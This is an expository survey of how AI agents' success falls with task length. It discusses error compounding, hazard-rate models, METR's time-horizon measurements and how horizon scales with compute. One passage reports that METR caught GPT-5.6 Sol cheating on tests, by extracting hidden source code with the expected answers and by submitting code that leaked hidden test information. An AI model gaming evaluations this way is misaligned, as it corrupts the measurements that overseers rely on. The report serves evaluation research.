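Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words were worth 46 and −64, the correct answers would be 46 and then −18. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

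The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the largest Qwen3 model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns, but these models became less accurate as the run went on.

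Larger models lasted many more turns, and the improvement didn't seem to shrink as models grew. A test of the first turn alone would have missed most of this difference. However, Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law to so few model sizes, and they compared parameter counts, not training compute, so the experiment doesn't show how task length responds to compute.

The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they had to do everything together. The difficulty was keeping track of the total while also looking up and adding numbers.

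### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy may be falling because the conversation gets longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower on later turns than on the first, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate. This may be because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum can be a plausible way to continue a transcript full of them.

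However, self-conditioning can't explain why the largest Qwen3 model lasted fewer than 15 turns, because the researchers counted a run as failed from its first mistake, and self-conditioning begins only after that. It matters more in tasks where an agent can still recover, because the first error makes a second more likely. Sinha and colleagues looked for this in other researchers' notes on failed runs in more realistic settings. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (the web-browsing and file-handling test), 33% on a simulated shopping task and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which step was wrong.

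Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they may have treated each turn as a fresh start. Hiding older turns also helped models that didn't reason first. Asking models to check their previous answers was less successful. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 models often made mistakes while checking.

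### How many steps can a model do at once?

In another version of the test, the model received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models of 2025, couldn't manage more than six words. The table gives the results for four models that reasoned first. The values in the last column come from applying the formula for H in reverse.

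| Model (2025) | Words added at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The exact lengths are uncertain because the researchers ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times. Addition is also an unusual task because a model could in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers got similar results with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel.

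The way a model uses inference compute also matters. Sinha and colleagues sampled many short answers from a Gemma3 model and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have used. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning helped a great deal.

### Ord's half-life

Most real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task by the time it takes a person. He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. Its chance of success then halves with each additional half-life:

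success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, which equals the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures the human work involved, and METR (2026) cautions that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

Under the model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating the process, because the chances of success multiply. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. Horizons for other success rates can be calculated the same way. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one-seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about one-seven-hundredth. An agent with a half-life of an hour would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 52-second tasks 99% of the time.

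Ord compared his curve with METR's results for six agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. His curve fitted some agents better than METR's and others worse, and seemed about as good overall despite having one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical test and called the evidence only suggestive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The half-life model predicts a ratio of only 3.1, and noise is a less convincing explanation when the error is usually in the same direction.

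### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The constant λ sets the overall time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's first model. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

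The table shows what this change means for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. It includes METR's log-logistic curve, with a slope of 0.8, which puts the 80% horizon within the range that Kwa and colleagues reported.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
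| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds | 25% |

The three curves give the same result for the one-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Ord reports that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Kwa and colleagues had already said that they couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

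A curve of this kind may fall even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. The average success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 48.5% on two-hour tasks and about 40% on three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate appears to fall from 35% to 25% and then 18%, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

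*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. In the example, an agent that tries a one-hour task twice has an 81% chance of succeeding both times if the task is easy and a 16% chance if it is hard, or 48.5% on average. This average equals its success rate on a single two-hour task, which is always the case when the hazard within each task is constant. If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding twice is as hard as succeeding once on a task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

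Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five models with the longest horizons in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, evidence of a rise depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, no leading model showed a clear rise.

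Even the stronger result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Zhao assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on for longer. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. By contrast, a constant hazard per minute would make the expected number of fatal slips rise fifteenfold over that range.

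Tests on other tasks also give some evidence of a rising hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the hazard accelerates over a run and recommends expecting less than the constant-rate formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant hazard, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors between steps. Correlation alone would raise the success rate, since clustered errors spoil fewer runs, so the later steps must also have become more error-prone or the longer tasks must have been harder. But the pattern isn't uniform, as the ten models' average success rate fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% and rose slightly on the longest tasks.

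### Repaired mistakes and missing ideas

An agent can complete longer tasks without making fewer mistakes if it repairs the ones it makes, an ability that a test of single steps wouldn't detect. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm. Then only one step in 1,000 ends the task, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Kwa and colleagues found signs of better error recovery in transcripts of failed runs, where a newer model adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

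Some failures have little to do with accumulated slips. If 30% of tasks need an idea that the model doesn't have, its chance of completing a task of H steps is at most 0.7 × p^H, where p is its step accuracy. At a step accuracy of 99%, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time falls from 69 steps to 33. No task length gives 80% success, even with perfect step accuracy.

METR's repeated runs suggest that an AI's success depends heavily on the particular task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that an AI's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If success depended only on task length and chance, the figure would have been about 60%. This pattern would appear if the AI lacked ideas that some tasks require, but also if tasks differed greatly in how many difficult steps they contain.

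*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that such differences greatly reduce the horizon at high success rates. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. People who work on METR's estimates replied that METR's method already reflects most of this variation. One of them had built a similar statistical model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, and suggested that Moss's result was low partly because it included tasks whose human completion times were guesses.

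## How does the measured task-completion time horizon grow with compute?

Between 2019 and 2025, the length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate rose roughly as the square root of effective compute. Each doubling of length took about four times as much effective compute, so the return to each additional FLOP fell even though the trend over time was exponential. Since 2024 this time horizon has grown much faster, and it isn't clear how much of the speedup comes from better returns to compute.

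### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. A task that takes one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or the times that testers needed. The professionals start each task without any background, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, not to someone who already knows the project.

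AI agents then attempt each task several times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions, and it can be rearranged as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

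80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

METR measured a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, but the model's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes long tasks that are bundles of short ones. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI agents could share the work.

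### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and published new doubling times for the 50% horizon.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the acceleration comes from the new tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new suite, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Progress was faster after 2024 on both suites, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR included.

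In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time is probably slightly too short. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about four months.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the suite has few that the strongest models can't do.

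### Why steady growth suggests a power law

These trends describe growth over time. To relate the horizon to compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by assuming that it depends only on effective compute. It follows that

growth of horizon = elasticity × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 3.6-fold a year counts as ln 3.6, or 1.28.

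Whitfill and colleagues then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute is the only thing limiting those experiments. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth of algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute also rise together, the equation becomes

growth of horizon = elasticity × (1 + r) × growth of compute

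The horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute must have been constant, which means the horizon followed a power law in compute. Under that power law, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growth fell from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 196 days to 392.

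The assumption about experiments leaves no room for AI researchers to speed up progress without more compute, so the model rules out a runaway process driven by software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect. If compute growth halved while hiring continued at its usual pace, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

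The case for a constant elasticity also depends on steady growth, and METR's newer doubling times suggest that growth in the time horizon has sped up. Even perfectly steady trends wouldn't show that compute caused the growth, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years follow a power law when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated.

### A test with Llama and Qwen

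Whitfill and colleagues therefore chose two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in which the models differed in compute but had almost the same algorithms and data. For most of the models, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all 30 data points. If the horizon is a power law in compute with the same exponent for every combination, the points should lie on parallel straight lines on a log-log plot. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

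The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the extra compute for the larger models went only into more parameters. The Chinchilla law implies that this wastes compute. Whitfill and colleagues used the law to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. R² then rose to 0.949, and the slope was 0.454. At that slope, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

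Some levelling remained after the adjustment. A curve whose elasticity falls as compute rises fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though adding an extra parameter can never make the fit worse. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, both much weaker than today's best models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

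They then forecast the time horizon under slower compute growth, using OpenAI's spending projections as reported in 2025. In these projections, compute growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach one-month tasks seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the elasticity also falls as compute rises, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

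The direction of these forecasts seems more reliable than their dates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new suite in August 2025. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by February 2026, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice that. The estimates for both models are uncertain, but a forecast based on the older, slower trend will probably give dates that are too late, whatever happens to compute.

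### An elasticity of about one half

The elasticity can also be estimated from the trends over time. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Together they make effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. With the horizon growing 3.6-fold a year,

elasticity = ln 3.6 / ln 14 ≈ 0.49

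Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, which would raise the elasticity to 0.56. All these figures are close to the 0.454 estimated from Llama and Qwen, which is encouraging because that estimate didn't use the trend over time.

Whitfill and colleagues worked backward from the slope of 0.454 to estimate how fast algorithms must have improved. Their best estimate, 3.5-fold a year, is close to earlier work, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is looser than it appears.

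An elasticity of one half means diminishing returns per FLOP. A hundredfold increase in compute makes the horizon ten times as long, but each additional FLOP then extends it by a tenth as much as before.

These returns are much better than we would expect from the compounding of errors alone. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, with an exponent of 0.15, and task length rose in inverse proportion to errors, the horizon's elasticity would also be 0.15. The horizon would then have doubled about every 21 months, instead of every six or seven.

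In METR's data, the failure rate declines as a task goes on, which could account for part of the gap. On the Weibull curve that Ord accepted, the total risk of failure grows only as the 0.6 power of task length. If a better model cuts that risk by the same proportion at every length, halving it makes the horizon 3.2 times as long instead of twice. That raises the predicted elasticity from 0.15 to 0.25, still only half the observed figure. Larger models may also fix more of their mistakes, or improve more on the few decisions that determine whether a task succeeds than on the average token. Better training methods can't be the whole explanation, because the slope was nearly as high within the Llama and Qwen families, where the methods hardly changed.

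The relationship between time horizon and compute is considerably different for recent years. The table shows the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute under different assumptions about algorithms, with training compute growing fivefold a year in every case.

| Period | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 2.8-fold | 0.49 |
| Since 2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.73 |
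| Since 2023 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 0.44 to 0.34 |
| Since 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.1 |

The higher efficiency gains come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pre-training. It measures how quickly later models can match an existing capability level with less compute, which may be easier than reaching a new level first. Faster algorithmic progress would produce the same trend as in the last row with an elasticity below one half, so the elasticity above 1 in that row is not enough to show that diminishing returns have ended.

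Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, offers another explanation. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that companies had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs, because they had started from almost nothing. This increase would hardly show on a chart of the horizon against total training compute, so the gains would look like better returns to compute.

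Ord expects the effect to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes total training compute only 5.5 times as large. He also thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly. From OpenAI's charts of results on a mathematics contest, he estimates that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, or 100 times as much inference compute. These are rough readings of charts from which OpenAI had removed some of the numbers, and they concern one kind of test. But if he is right, the growth since 2024 is a poor guide to the effect of the next increase in compute.

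### What the longest tasks cost to run

METR's headline figures also give little information about inference compute. METR notes that the original study gave models enough tokens for their success rates to plateau. If newer models need more inference compute to plateau, some of the growth in the horizon comes from using more of it on each task. METR's more recent expenditure horizon compares people and agents that have the same budget.

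Ord calculated hourly rates for AI models from a 2025 METR chart that plots task length against the cost of running each model. He divided the model's cost for a task by the time the task takes a person. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour whatever the length of the task. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest, but $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

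On these figures, GPT-5's cost per task rises from about $10 to $240 while the task becomes 2.7 times as long, an average elasticity of about 0.3 with respect to inference spending. For each model, task length grew faster than spending at low budgets and almost stopped growing at high budgets, so returns went from increasing to diminishing.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which suggests that METR's trend partly reflects heavier spending. Ord calls this moderate evidence, since the chart covered few models and METR had only estimated the prices of some OpenAI models. He suspected that the true costs of those models might be several times lower.

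Tests without written reasoning avoid much of this problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks without letting it reason in text before answering. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved so much of the test. An earlier study by the same team predicted that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The model's ability without written reasoning has therefore improved faster than the team expected, so heavier use of inference can't explain all the recent progress.

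### How reliable are the measurements?

METR's suite has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The post on modelling assumptions finds that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

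With so few tasks, a handful can change the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, a few tasks raised the horizon instead. It falls from 12 hours to just over seven if METR leaves out the public tasks, almost entirely because that removes a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

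A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its record improves, because the horizon depends on the slope of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Across a range of reasonable curves, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

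Errors of this size matter a lot for judging a single model but much less for estimating the elasticity. If METR overestimated every human time by half, the elasticity wouldn't change. An error that affects only the newest models would change it, but the horizon doubled about 12 times between 2019 and 2025, so even a twofold overestimate of the newest models' horizons would account for only one of those doublings.

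Cheating can cause much larger errors. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
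|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts removes results for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, so that judgment isn't independent evidence for the trend.

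Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more generally that the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. This suggests that the growth rate applies more widely than the horizon lengths themselves, although the horizon for real work could still have a different elasticity with respect to compute.

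### Must the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

A system that could reliably complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no length at which it failed half the time. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such a system by a particular date has reason to think the horizon will at some point grow faster than exponentially.

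The argument depends on what "any task" means. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a system could match them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids this problem by defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

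That difference is less dramatic than it sounds. If the AI and human success rates both follow logistic curves, they cross at a task length T given by

log T = (β_a log h_a − β_p log h_p) / (β_a − β_p)

where a stands for the AI and p for people. Suppose the AI's slope stays at 1.4 times the human slope. Each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon then adds 3.5 doublings to T, which would turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into one of 1.9 months. Growth would be faster but still exponential.

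T becomes infinite at a finite date only if the two slopes become equal. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.5, while an AI has a horizon of 300 minutes. If the AI's slope is 0.6, the curves cross at a task length of about 51 days. If its slope is 0.55, they cross at 34 years. Such figures can become extreme. The one in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is equal to more than 800,000 years. According to the discussion there, the AI slope has basically caught up with the human one, but human testers with better incentives would probably have had a better slope.

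It is doubtful that the AI slope is changing. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the question of why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. A constant slope would produce this pattern, because the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. The apparent approach to the human slope may therefore be noise, which the formula for T greatly magnifies.

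METR's original study found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has sped up since then, and Moss finds that four trend shapes now fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

If the horizon grows as a power law in compute, no finite amount of compute can make it infinite, however large the exponent. Reaching an infinite horizon with finite effective compute would require the elasticity (the percentage increase in horizon per 1% increase in compute) to keep rising without limit. The elasticity fell slightly with scale in the Llama and Qwen families. Among leading models it appears to have risen since 2024, but only if algorithmic progress and growth in the compute used for reasoning didn't speed up at the same time.

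## How do the same models look on different metrics side by side?

The same family of models can show different returns to compute on different metrics. Suppose the smallest model in a family gets 10% of steps wrong, and the error rate per step falls as C^−0.154, where C is training compute relative to that model. The Chinchilla law gives this exponent for reducible loss. If every step is equally likely to go wrong and one mistake ruins a task, the rest of the table follows from the error rate.

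| Measure | C = 1 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 | Shape against log compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 90% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | levels off |
| Nines of reliability per step | 1 | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.39 | 2.85 | straight line |
| Task length at 50% success (steps) | 6.6 | 19.7 | 57.8 | 168 | 488 | exponential (a power law in C) |
| Success on a 10-step task | 35% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 99% | levels off |
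| Success on a 100-step task | 0.003% | 3% | 30% | 66% | 87% | S-shaped |

Successive thousandfold increases in compute raise step accuracy by 6.5, 2.3, 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points, so someone who tracked only that metric might conclude that further scaling would help little. The same four increases raise the success rate on the 100-step task by 3, 27, 36 and 21 points. Measured in nines, step accuracy rises by 0.46 each time.

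A measure with no upper limit can still have steeply diminishing returns per FLOP. Task length has no ceiling, and each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.9, but a millionfold increase makes tasks only about nine times as long. The first 999 extra units of compute add 13 steps and the next 999,000 add 38, so each extra unit in the second range adds about 1/350 as many steps as one in the first.

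### Does more compute buy a lasting lead?

Whether a measure has a ceiling matters more when two developers are compared. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a leader and a follower who each spend $1,000 on a training run in the first year. The follower's spending then stays the same, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, so the follower's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

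On their formula, the gap in log-loss peaks at about 0.2 nats after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 nats after ten years and 0.01 after 20. The leader's advantage looks temporary only because the gap is the difference between two losses approaching the same floor. The ratio of the follower's reducible loss to the leader's grows indefinitely, by about 22% a year.

Fogelson and colleagues turned this observation into a general classification. They call a metric "meek" if the gap eventually closes for any two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. In symbols, P(C) is meek if

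P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every starting compute C₀ and every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1. If the gap doesn't close, the metric is "mighty". They consider only metrics that change smoothly with compute and never fall as it rises, which is reasonable because a developer can discard a larger model that turns out worse.

In the first table, step accuracy and success on a fixed task are meek metrics, while nines and task length are mighty ones. Suppose the follower's effective compute grows a thousandfold every five years and the leader's grows a millionfold, which is roughly what the rates above imply. After five years the follower is in the 10^3 column and the leader is in the 10^6 column. After ten years they are in the 10^6 and 10^12 columns. Between years five and ten, the gap in step accuracy shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.0, while the gap in nines doubles from 0.46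 to 0.92 and the gap in task length grows from 38 steps to 430. The gap on the 100-step task widens from 27 points to 57 over the same period, then falls to 32 by year fifteen.

### Ceilings and the log log C boundary

Every bounded metric is meek. Both developers' compute grows indefinitely, so both scores approach the curve's upper limit and the difference between them shrinks to zero. That limit can be below 100%, as on a test where faulty marking caps every model at 95%.

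Unbounded metrics are harder to classify, because some rise so slowly that the gap still closes. The dividing line is a metric that grows as log log C, for which the gap stays constant. In the example, the leader's compute always has twice as many zeros as the follower's (six against three, then 12 against six). The number of zeros is log₁₀ C, and taking the logarithm again turns the factor of two into a constant difference of 0.30. Any unbounded metric that grows more slowly than log log C is meek, provided that the gain for each step in log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

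Hardly any realistic metric grows at a rate close to log log C, which in base 10 rises only from 1 to 2 as compute goes from 10^10 to 10^100. So if a metric rises without limit, the leader almost certainly keeps its lead on it.

It is hard to know whether a curve will keep rising, because one that has risen for ten orders of magnitude could level off in the eleventh. In Jones's work on board games, Elo ratings eventually stopped rising as players used more inference compute. Fogelson and colleagues therefore classify Elo as meek with respect to inference compute, though it is mighty with respect to training compute in the games where ratings are still rising.

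Many bounded metrics have a closely related unbounded one. A chess engine's win rate against people can't exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so extra compute no longer matters on that measure, but the engine's strength against other engines can keep rising. Fogelson and colleagues give an example from safety testing. The share of tests on which a model misbehaves is bounded, but the expected harm also depends on how much damage each misbehaviour does. If the share halved and the damage per incident tripled every year, expected harm would rise by 50% a year. They say the choice between the two metrics in such a pair should depend on which one tracks what people value.

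The same classification works for inference compute. When a model makes k attempts at a problem and a checker picks out any correct answer, the success rate often follows exp(−ck^(−d)), with c and d positive. This is the Gompertz form again, so the success rate is meek and the corresponding nines are mighty. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when training and inference budgets grow together, as they do at leading developers.

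### One trend in METR's data, two opposite gaps

To show the effect with a familiar measure, Fogelson and colleagues used METR's trend for the 50% time horizon to compare two hypothetical developers, a leader and a follower. Both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed, because it gets the shared gains from hardware and algorithms but never increases its spending. A logistic curve, with a 50% horizon five times as long as the 80% horizon, gives each developer's chance of success on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours.

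The table gives the leader's advantage at the start of each year, calculated from their published code.

| Year | Time horizon | 4-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31 minutes | 10 points | 19 points | 10 points |
| 2027 | 8 hours | 6 points | 33 points | 41 points |
| 2030 | 310 hours | 1 point | 13 points | 32 points |
| 2033 | 11,200 hours | 0.3 points | 3 points | 9 points |

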